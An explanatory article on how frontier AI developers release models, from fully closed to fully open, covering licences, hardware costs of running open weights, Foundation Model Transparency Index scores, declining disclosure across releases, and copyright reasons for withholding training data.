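# Closed and open release of frontier AI models: what developers publish about training data, weights and methods, and why

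## What can be published about a model, and what does each level of release allow?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It takes in text, and often images, audio or video, and produces text, computer code or other output. A fairly small number of companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. After training a model, the company must decide what to release. It can release everything it used and made, or it can sell the model's answers through a website and keep the rest private. Most companies do something in between, and people use "open" and "closed" to refer to quite different sets of files.

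What a developer publishes determines who can check its claims about the model, who can adapt the model, who can remove its safeguards, and whether anyone can withdraw it if releasing it was a mistake.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

Training a language model starts with data, mostly text from web pages, books and code repositories, plus a much smaller set of worked examples of good answers. Engineers filter the data and choose an architecture, the layout of the calculations that turn an input into an output. These calculations use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out more or less random. The training code feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment (a "token"), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

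Developing a model produces its weights. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights and the fairly modest code that runs a finished model can use it without seeing the training data.

Besides the weights, a developer can publish or withhold test results, system prompts and reasoning traces, each separately from the others. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer usually writes when it puts the model into a product. It comes before each user's message and can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. A reasoning trace is intermediate text that many recent models produce before the answer.

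In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, sorts the parts of a release into three groups by what outsiders can do with them. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the means of querying them. The second helps outsiders analyse risk, and includes the training data, records of how the developer collected it, information about the crowdworkers who helped adapt the model, and test results. The third helps them build a copy, and includes the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements that engineers log during training. Solaiman acknowledges that the groups overlap. For example, she puts training data in the second group, but nobody can rebuild the same model without the original data. A shorter list is enough for most purposes, and Open Future's *The Open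 Source AI Definition is a step forward* reports a consensus that it should consist of data, code and parameters.

### Six levels of release

Solaiman drew a gradient with six levels from the releases of 2018 to 2022. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and in the extreme case nobody outside knows that it exists. Her examples were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. Examples at this level become outdated because the public hears of a fully closed model only if its developer announces it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still used Flamingo, a Google model from 2022, as an example. Developers who announce such a model also choose what to show. Solaiman mentions image generators whose published samples contained only animals or human silhouettes.

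Staged release, Solaiman's second level, is a timetable for releasing a model. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The closest recent case is Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta offered to selected partners in a private preview in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Meta then released a version with open weights in October. It is doubtful that this counts as staged release, because Solaiman means intervals that the developer fixes beforehand, and in April Meta had said only that it hoped to open later versions.

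With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and people use it through an app or a web page. Midjourney v7, an image generator, is a current example. Outside testers can learn only a limited amount about the model this way. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the interface can hide content filters added to the model, and that the developer can replace the model without notice. A tester who finds a fault and returns a few days later to check it may therefore be testing a different model.

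A programming interface, or API, lets outside software send requests to a model. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way. Researchers can use an API to run thousands of test questions and sometimes learn things the developer never disclosed. For example, EleutherAI, an open research collective, used its own testing software to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. Some developers also allow fine-tuning through the API, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. Fine-tuning can override safeguards even through an API, but the developer can still monitor requests, limit their number and cut a user off.

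At the fifth level, people download the weights and run them on their own machines, so the developer loses all of that control. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, and a newer one is Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026. A hosting platform can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but this doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

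Fully open release adds the training data and training code. Solaiman's examples came from organisations founded to be open. EleutherAI built the GPT-J and GPT-Neo models and the Pile dataset, and BigScience, a community of over 1,000 researchers, built the language model BLOOM. A more recent example is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, from 2025.

At the hosted, programming-interface and downloadable levels, the developer also has to decide whether to give access to everybody or only to approved people. Restricting access works reasonably well when the model stays on the developer's servers, but it is harder to enforce with downloads because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague.

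Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale. They leave out staged release, split access through a programming interface by whether it allows fine-tuning, and split full release by licence. The table uses their levels and examples, except for the last example, which is Solaiman's.

| Level of access | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Outsiders cannot interact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
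| Hosted access | Outsiders use it only through a particular app or interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Outside software can send requests | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Outsiders can also adapt the model to their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Anyone can download the weights and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Anyone can download all three, but the licence limits what they may do | BLOOM (BigScience) |
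| Fully open | Anyone can download, use and modify all three without restriction | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

BLOOM, which Solaiman had counted as fully open, moves down a row because of its licence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares a fully closed model to a private hedge fund's trading algorithm, and an API to the service behind a website builder such as Squarespace.

Set against Solaiman's six levels, an outsider's practical powers look like this:

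| Level | Query | Audit | Fine-tune | Run privately | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Staged | Depends on the stage; often partners first | Partners, between stages | Depends on the stage | Only once the weights are out | Only if data and code follow |
| Hosted | Yes, by hand | Outputs only, with filters and version unknown | No | No | No |
| Programming interface | Yes, in bulk | Systematic tests of outputs | Only where the developer offers it | No | No |
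| Downloadable | Yes, without limit | Outputs and inner workings, but not the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully open | Yes, without limit | Outputs, inner workings, data and code | Yes | Yes | In principle |

The biggest jump is between the programming interface and the download. With a download, outsiders can look inside the model, keep sensitive documents on their own machines and use one unchanging version for years, but the developer can no longer see what people do with it. "In principle" in the last cell is a large qualification, because anyone who rebuilds a model has to pay for the computing power again.

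### Open-weight and open source

Companies and many journalists call any downloadable model "open source", but the term fits weights poorly. In ordinary software, the source code is what a programmer reads and edits, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. People can alter weights by fine-tuning them, but nobody can read several hundred billion numbers and see how the developer arrived at them. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe most public releases as open-weight. They note that Meta's Llama models come with code for running the model but not for training it, under a licence with restrictive conditions.

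The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. According to InfoQ (2024), it requires developers to release the model's parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information". The last requirement proved contentious. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that developers need not release the training data itself, but must describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

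The release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* asked developers to describe the provenance, scope and characteristics of all their training data, including data they cannot share, and to explain how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. It also asked them to list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and to say where to get both.

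Some people in the open-source world wanted the definition of open-source AI to require release of the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports their argument that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The organisation replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models that can learn from freely shareable data alone, while proprietary developers kept training on everything else.

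Much of the support for that answer is legal. All Things Open published the argument that European exceptions for text and data mining let a developer train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them, so a duty to publish the dataset could force a developer to break the law. Such a duty would also rule out open-source models trained on private material such as medical records. During the drafting, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* raised an incentive problem as well. Critics can easily find questionable material in public datasets such as the Pile or the Allen Institute's Dolma. Proving that a closed developer used the same material is much harder and more expensive, so the blame falls on developers that disclose their data.

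These are good reasons to think that few developers would have adopted a strict rule. They are a weaker answer to the critics' concerns about verification. The developer writes the description of the data, and where the data can't be shared, outsiders cannot check whether it included a particular book or patient record. It is also unclear who decides when a rebuilt system is "substantially equivalent". Still, the compromise won support from some organisations with no obvious wish to protect secretive developers. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* listed Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineering team among the endorsers, and expected the complaints to come from companies that publish weights and say nothing about data. EleutherAI's support probably matters most, because it had published its own training data.

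"Open source" now has two meanings in AI. Bengio and colleagues use it for models released with their data. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a model can be open source without being fully open.

### What a licence can restrict

A licence lets the developer sue people who break its terms, but it doesn't technically stop them from running a model they have downloaded. Some licences impose few restrictions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, its smaller model, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Other licences restrict particular uses, as BLOOM's does, or particular users. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to Muse Spark Open. Developers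 can also vary the terms by model size. Alibaba released its small Qwen2 models under permissive terms and the large ones under custom terms.

Solaiman and colleagues observe that customised licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and hard to enforce. They probably bind a cloud company with a legal department but do very little to stop an anonymous person who has a copy of the weights. A licence therefore mostly protects the developer's business and is a weak tool against misuse. Its legal basis is also uncertain. InfoQ noted that the open-source definition does not prescribe a particular licensing mechanism, because copyright questions about data and parameters are still evolving.

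### Openness and transparency

Openness is how much of a model a developer releases, and transparency is how much the developer discloses about it. A model can have one without much of the other. Llama 4 is fairly open because anyone can download its weights, but users don't get the training data or the code that produced those weights. DeepMind never let the public use Gopher, but outsiders could learn a good deal about how it was built from the company's 2021 paper, which gave the number of parameters (280 billion) and the share of each source in the training text.

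Researchers therefore measure the two separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers on disclosure whether or not they release weights. Which one an outsider needs depends on the task. A hospital that wants to keep patient notes on its own computers needs weights. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books needs disclosure, since downloading the model will help her very little.

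### Available is not the same as usable

The table above describes what a release permits. Solaiman came to think that her gradient had missed whether people can actually do what the release permits. In 2025 she and her colleagues separated a component's availability from its accessibility, which they broke into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs. Utility is how well the model's abilities suit the user, including whether it supports their language. The documentation for Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable Meta model with 405 billion parameters, listed eight languages, while the documentation for DeepSeek's v3 listed dozens.

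A closed model can be much easier to use than an open one. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked how many people in the audience had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one. She contrasted ChatGPT, which anyone can use, with Llama 405B, which was sometimes too expensive for people to run for meaningful work. Ease of use also helps bad actors. The man who blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, which did not require access to model weights.

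A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory, so the hardware needed depends mostly on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bits each takes up. Eight bits make a byte, so the memory in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a usual precision for training, it needs 816 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,632 gigabytes. Developers can also round the weights off to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This saves memory but may reduce quality somewhat.

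Running the model takes extra working space, and Solaiman and colleagues use a rule of thumb of about 20%. They also give figures for two common Nvidia data-centre chips: the H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory at roughly $25,000, and the H200, with 141 gigabytes at roughly $32,000. Those are prices from early 2025 and exclude the servers around the chips. Applied to 816 billion parameters, their figures give:

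| Bits per parameter | Weights alone | With 20% extra | H100 chips | H200 chips | Cost of the H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 1,958 GB | 25 | 14 | $448,000 |
| 8 | 816 GB | 979 GB | 13 | 7 | $224,000 |
| 4 | 408 GB | 490 GB | 7 | 4 | $128,000 |

Data-centre servers commonly hold eight such chips, so the 16-bit version needs two H200 servers or four H100 servers. The 8-bit version fits on one H200 server, and the 4-bit version fits on one server of either kind.

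The 20% is a rough figure because a model stores intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far, and this store grows with the length of the text. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that the store alone takes 123 gigabytes for Llama 405B at its full length of 128,000 tokens. Muse Spark Open accepts up to a million tokens, so using its full length will probably require more than 20%.

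Muse Spark Open consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* puts the number of parameters active at a time at 42 billion. This design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, as Menow's *Muse Spark Open* explains, because the idle parts must still be available for the next token.

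People without a data centre can run Meta's model on Apple desktop computers. According to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), it runs on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, or on four with 256 gigabytes each, and the four cost about $38,000. Menow adds that these set-ups are for the 4-bit version. By the sum above, that version's 490 gigabytes would barely fit in one 512-gigabyte machine, but the operating system also needs memory and 4-bit formats store scaling factors alongside the weights, which presumably explains the second computer. Intel claims, in an announcement carried in IT-Online's *Intel throws support behind Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026), that four of its forthcoming cards can host a model of this size. At the basic 160 gigabytes per card, four cards have 640 gigabytes, which is enough for the 4-bit version but not an 8-bit one.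 Menow also mentions versions that need only about 300 gigabytes, or some three bits per parameter, though users would have to test how well these answer.

Fine-tuning needs even more memory. Solaiman and colleagues put full fine-tuning of Llama 405B at 3.25 terabytes, or around eight bytes per parameter. At the same ratio, Muse Spark Open would need about 6.5 terabytes. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, but this sometimes reduces performance. So although everyone is formally free to modify a very large open model, full fine-tuning, at least, is practical only for well-funded organisations.

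Smaller models need much less hardware. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so by the same formula it needs 60 gigabytes at 16 bits. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that this version runs on a single H100, and that a 4-bit version of about 18 gigabytes fits on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Someone with that card can run the 4-bit version privately at home.

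Most people will use the larger model through a company that hosts the weights and sells access through a programming interface. They can choose between hosts and move if one raises its prices. Closed models can also have more than one seller; Solaiman and colleagues listed third parties as well as the developers offering GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But open weights also give customers the option of running the same model on their own hardware. Customers who stay with a host send their documents to its servers and depend on it to keep the same version running.

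## How much do developers disclose, and how is it measured?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose models, or "foundation models". Releasing a model's weights earns only one point directly. Researchers from Stanford and several other American universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, as the index's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented it as the newest in late July 2026.

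### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, paid data workers, computing power, energy, code and money. The 30 model indicators cover the model's size and architecture, its abilities and risks, its built-in safeguards and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it deals with misuse.

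Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. For example, one upstream indicator covers the hardware used for a model's final training run. To earn the point, the developer must give the type of chip and the number of chips, to at least one significant figure. "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" would be enough. In 2024 Meta answered that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, in 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips, but not the number of chips. That could be 10,000 chips running for a month or 100,000 running for three days, so outsiders can't tell how big a cluster Meta used.

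For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed. The team wrote the reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, using their websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. It also ran an AI agent over the same sources and checked what the agent found. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The team did not score the other ten companies. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

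Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and could object or add information. Companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

The scorers use the companies' reports and public documents to judge whether each answer is specific enough. A point therefore means that a company has made a specific enough statement, which may or may not be true.

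### The December 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition.

| Company | Model | Weights | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | IBM | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Google | 41 |
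| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about how they built their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 out of 30 for the model and 17.8 out of 36 downstream. Midjourney and Mistral got no upstream points. Eight companies scored zero on the five training data indicators, which cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data or released training code. Only IBM and Writer said what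 their models cost. IBM put the total for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run.

Test results are easier to find. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company adequately reported how much of its test material was also in the training data. This is a serious omission because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

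Google, OpenAI and Meta have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 total | 2024 total | 2025 total | 2025 upstream (of 34) | 2025 model (of 30) | 2025 downstream (of 36) | Scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 13 | 20 | Gemini 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 13 | 21 | o3 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 7 | 12 | 12 | Llama 4 |

Wan and colleagues show the domain scores only in a chart, so the domain figures above are calculated from their subdomain percentages, totals and summary statistics. One passage in their paper gives Meta 28 points, but only 31 fits the published mean. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the scores describe what they disclosed around mid-2025.

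Google and OpenAI scored zero on the four indicators for basic model information, such as size and architecture, while Meta earned three of the four points. But Meta earned none of the five points for safeguards built into the model, while OpenAI earned four and Google two. OpenAI earned its only upstream point for an answer about how it acquires data.

Meta's decline was broad. In 2024 it scored 15 points upstream, 25 for the model and 20 downstream. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Meta's Llama 2 ranked first of ten models in the first edition.

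### Do companies that release weights disclose more?

Open-weight developers disclose more on average than closed ones. The five open-weight developers average 50.0 points and the eight closed ones 34.9, and the open group is ahead in all three domains. Much of the gap is due to IBM, without which the open average drops to 38.8. The median, which a single very high score hardly affects, is higher for the closed developers (37) than for the open ones (32). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known than IBM's, average 29.7, almost exactly the same as the closed developers other than Writer.

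Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see how many parameters it has and how they are arranged, so keeping those details secret would be pointless. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But the three best-known open developers disclose about as little about training data as the closed ones do. Each earned only one of the five points for data properties, by stating how much data it had used.

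Wan and colleagues offer another explanation for the top scores, which is that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and how the developer tested the model. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, against about 30 for the seven that also sell to consumers. Who a company sells to seems to predict its score better than whether it releases its weights. But Amazon is in the business group and scored only 39, and 13 companies are too few to separate the two explanations reliably.

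### How much of the fall is real?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the team relied on its own search for public information. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, much of it because the team had asked.

The biggest of several causes of the fall in 2025 is probably that the index scored different companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, nine of which were scored again in 2025. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, so about two-thirds of the 17-point drop comes from the change in companies.

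The fall among the nine was modest overall, but some scores rose or fell sharply. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six points.

Stricter criteria account for some of this. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. It must also publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible test. The team relaxed some other requirements. It asks for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them, and a company that lacks a piece of information can often earn the point by naming the supplier that has it.

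Nobody has scored the 2025 models by the 2024 criteria, so the exact effect of the new criteria is unknown. They could easily explain the small drops in Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's scores. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta and OpenAI, because Wan and colleagues found specific information that these companies had disclosed about earlier models but not about the new ones. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and had described how it enforces its usage rules, with automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans. For o3, it didn't name the supplier, and the system card contained much less about enforcement.

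Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful request the model should handle with care, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. It also lost points for its account of the training stages, their purposes and its instructions to people who produced training data. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it had used and the size of its training data, which it had earlier put at 1.2 trillion tokens.

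Mistral lost its point for open weights, but this does not clearly show that the company became less open. The point was lost because the index scores one flagship model per company, and Mistral's flagship changed from the downloadable Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Under the same rule, Google gets no credit for Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

### Equal weights and self-written reports

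Every indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for describing its training data well enough for outsiders to reassemble it. This equal weighting might not matter to a customer who wants to know whether a model is safe to put into a product, but it makes the total misleading for someone interested in how companies build their models. OpenAI scored four points more than Meta overall, but its lead comes entirely from the downstream domain. In the upstream and model domains alone, Google has 21 points out of 64, Meta 19 and OpenAI 14.

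Yes-or-no scoring also loses information. Meta's disclosure of 7.38 million chip hours scores zero, the same as disclosing nothing, though an engineer can learn quite a lot from the figure. A company can also earn some points by saying that a contract forbids it to disclose the answer, in which case outsiders learn why the information is missing but still don't have it.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. One plausible reason is that a company knows things about itself that no search will find. Another is that a company that refuses to fill in a questionnaire about transparency may be secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested the second possibility with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of those six points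 on average, and the others earned 3.5. So the companies that declined seem somewhat more secretive, but the gap on these six indicators is much smaller than the gap in the totals. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the reports themselves. For 59% of the upstream indicators, no company earned the point unless it had written its own report.

Readers do learn more from these public reports, so not all of this is bias. But a high score partly reflects effort. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the sample answers the team supplied, which suggests that any company with a few willing employees could raise its score considerably. Fewer companies are making that effort. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with only 30% in 2025.

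Google, OpenAI and Meta all wrote their own reports, so comparing them is reasonably fair, and a poor search for information can't explain their low scores. Anthropic scored higher than all three without writing a report, although its staff did respond at length to the draft scores.

The index team has ties to some of the companies it scores. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the main researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and state that the partnerships did not affect the scoring and that the team had settled all the scores before Klyman moved.

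### What later releases stop documenting

The index changed its criteria, so it is poorly suited to judging whether developers disclose less with each new model. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the same criteria to old and new models. It covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text before the developer teaches it to follow instructions. It uses 24 of the index's 2025 indicators, of which 15 concern data and the rest concern computing power, training methods, earlier models used as a starting point, and overlap between training data and tests.

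Islam and Zaman's sample has 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one release or a group of related models with shared documentation. Of these, 27 are open-weight. The other 14, which they call open-source or reproducible, come with enough code and information about the data for outsiders to try to rebuild them. Many of these come from non-profit and academic developers, which the index leaves out because it scores only companies.

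ChatGPT made a first pass through the technical reports and other official documents. Both researchers then checked every decision against the sources. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the study doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree. A developer got credit for information in an earlier report only if it had said that the information still applied to the later model.

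The open-weight entries average 5.19 points out of 24 and range from 1 to 10, while the reproducible entries average 16.07 and range from 14 to 18. Much of this gap results from the study's design, because publishing code and data both puts a model in the reproducible group and earns it points. Developers give the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight entries, but they adequately explain how they acquired it for only five and identify the largest public sources for just one, Meta's Llama 1. For none of the 27 do they provide training code or describe the data well enough for someone to reassemble it.

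Some of the zeros reflect the criteria more than the developers' openness. No entry earned the point for outside access to the training data, not even Olmo 3, whose data anyone can download. The criterion requires the developer to name an independent organisation that has access, which makes sense for a secretive company but hardly for a public dataset. Similarly, Llama 3.1 got no point for computing power because Meta had published a figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, without explaining how it had measured or estimated it.

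Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same model family. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. Developers lost credit 38 times on items they had documented before and gained it 28 times on new ones. They lost credit most often on how they had cleaned and filtered the data (13 losses and nine gains), followed by details of computing power (ten losses and six gains).

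For Llama 1, for example, Meta published a full list of sources and their shares: 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from C4 (a cleaned-up version of the same archive), 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from scientific papers and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2 it disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1 it gave shares again, but by broad type: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. A publisher can tell from the Llama 1 list that Meta trained on books, but can't tell from the Llama 3.1 percentages whether it did so again. Yet the Llama family's score, after falling from 10 to 6, rose to 8 because Meta described its filtering of the Llama 3.1 data in detail.

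DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases as it stopped disclosing details of its data processing, then its hardware, and finally the model's relation to earlier models. Google's Gemma 3 no longer earned credit for disclosing data size or naming the supplier of its computing power, though it gained a point for explaining its training objectives. Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9, then fell to 3. The Allen Institute's documentation changed quite a lot with Olmo 3, but the score stayed at its predecessor's 17 because three gains offset three losses.

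The evidence for a general decline is weaker than it looks from the totals. Two comparisons, Llama 1 with Llama 2 and the first Falcon models with Falcon 2, account for 13 of the 38 losses and only three of the gains. The other 22 comparisons have 25 gains and 25 losses. Some losses may also reflect careless documentation rather than new secrecy, since a developer that reused a method without saying so would lose the point.

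On the other hand, the sample probably overstates how much open-weight developers disclose. It normally included only models with a technical report, so developers that published none are mostly missing. The Llama sequence ends with version 3.1, so it omits Llama 4, the release at which Meta stopped publishing technical reports.

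## Why do developers withhold training data?

Developers seldom explain why they withhold training data, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from a few interviews, technical reports and, above all, court papers. Five reasons come up: copyright liability, competitive value, contracts with companies that sell data, personal data, and illegal or dangerous material in the data.

How convincing each reason is depends on what the developer would have to publish. A developer could release the data itself for anyone to download and search, list the sources, as Meta did for Llama 1, or describe the mix by broad type, as Meta did for Llama 3.1.

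| Reason | Publishing the data | Listing the sources | Describing the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright liability | Distributes further copies and lets owners search for their works | Tells owners where to look | Gives owners little to go on |
| Competitive value | Gives rivals the finished result of the filtering | Gives away little, unless a source is unusual | May give away proportions that took costly experiments to find |
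| Contracts with sellers | Would usually break the contract | Depends on the contract | Rarely a problem |
| Personal data | Exposes the people in it | Rarely a problem | Not a problem |
| Illegal or dangerous material | Spreads the material | May help people find it | Not a problem |

### How a list of sources helps a plaintiff

In the United States, a copyright plaintiff must plausibly claim that the defendant copied a particular work. If the claim survives the defendant's first objections, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A published list of training sources helps the plaintiff most before discovery, when the plaintiff knows only what the developer has published or others have found out.

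Meta listed the sources of Llama 1's training data in its February 2023 paper on the model. The books came from Project Gutenberg, which holds books out of copyright, and Books3, a part of EleutherAI's Pile dataset. EleutherAI had written in its paper on the Pile that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Authors could download Books3 and search it for their titles. In July 2023, the authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint traced Books3 from the Llama paper to the Pile and then to Bibliotik.

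Later in the case, lawyers can also use a list to count the works and to find other owners in the same position, whom they may ask the court to treat as one class. The count matters because American law sets damages per work. The range is $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, according to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026). At those rates, damages for the roughly 482,000 books in a later settlement with Anthropic would have been between about $360 million and $72 billion.

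Suing a developer is harder when the plaintiff has no list of the works used in training. Strike 3 Holdings, a producer of adult films, accuses Meta of downloading nearly 2,400 of its films to train video models. Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk* reports that Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Strike 3 had not specified which models Meta had trained on the films. Meta also suggested that individuals had downloaded them for private use. The judge let the case go ahead in June 2026 because Strike 3 was suing over the downloading and sharing of the films. Strike 3 had detected this by monitoring file-sharing networks and tracing 47 addresses to Meta. A novelist who objects only to the training has no such file-sharing traffic to use as evidence.

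### Why did Meta stop naming its sources?

The Llama 2 paper no longer named the sources of the training data. Meta released the model on 18 July 2023, less than two weeks after Kadrey and the others sued. Meta had probably decided what to leave out before it saw the complaint, but other AI companies already faced copyright suits by then, so its lawyers had good reason to expect one.

More direct evidence came out of the case. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported on an internal email in which a Meta product director set conditions for training on LibGen, a large pirate library. One condition was that Meta would not disclose that it had used LibGen.

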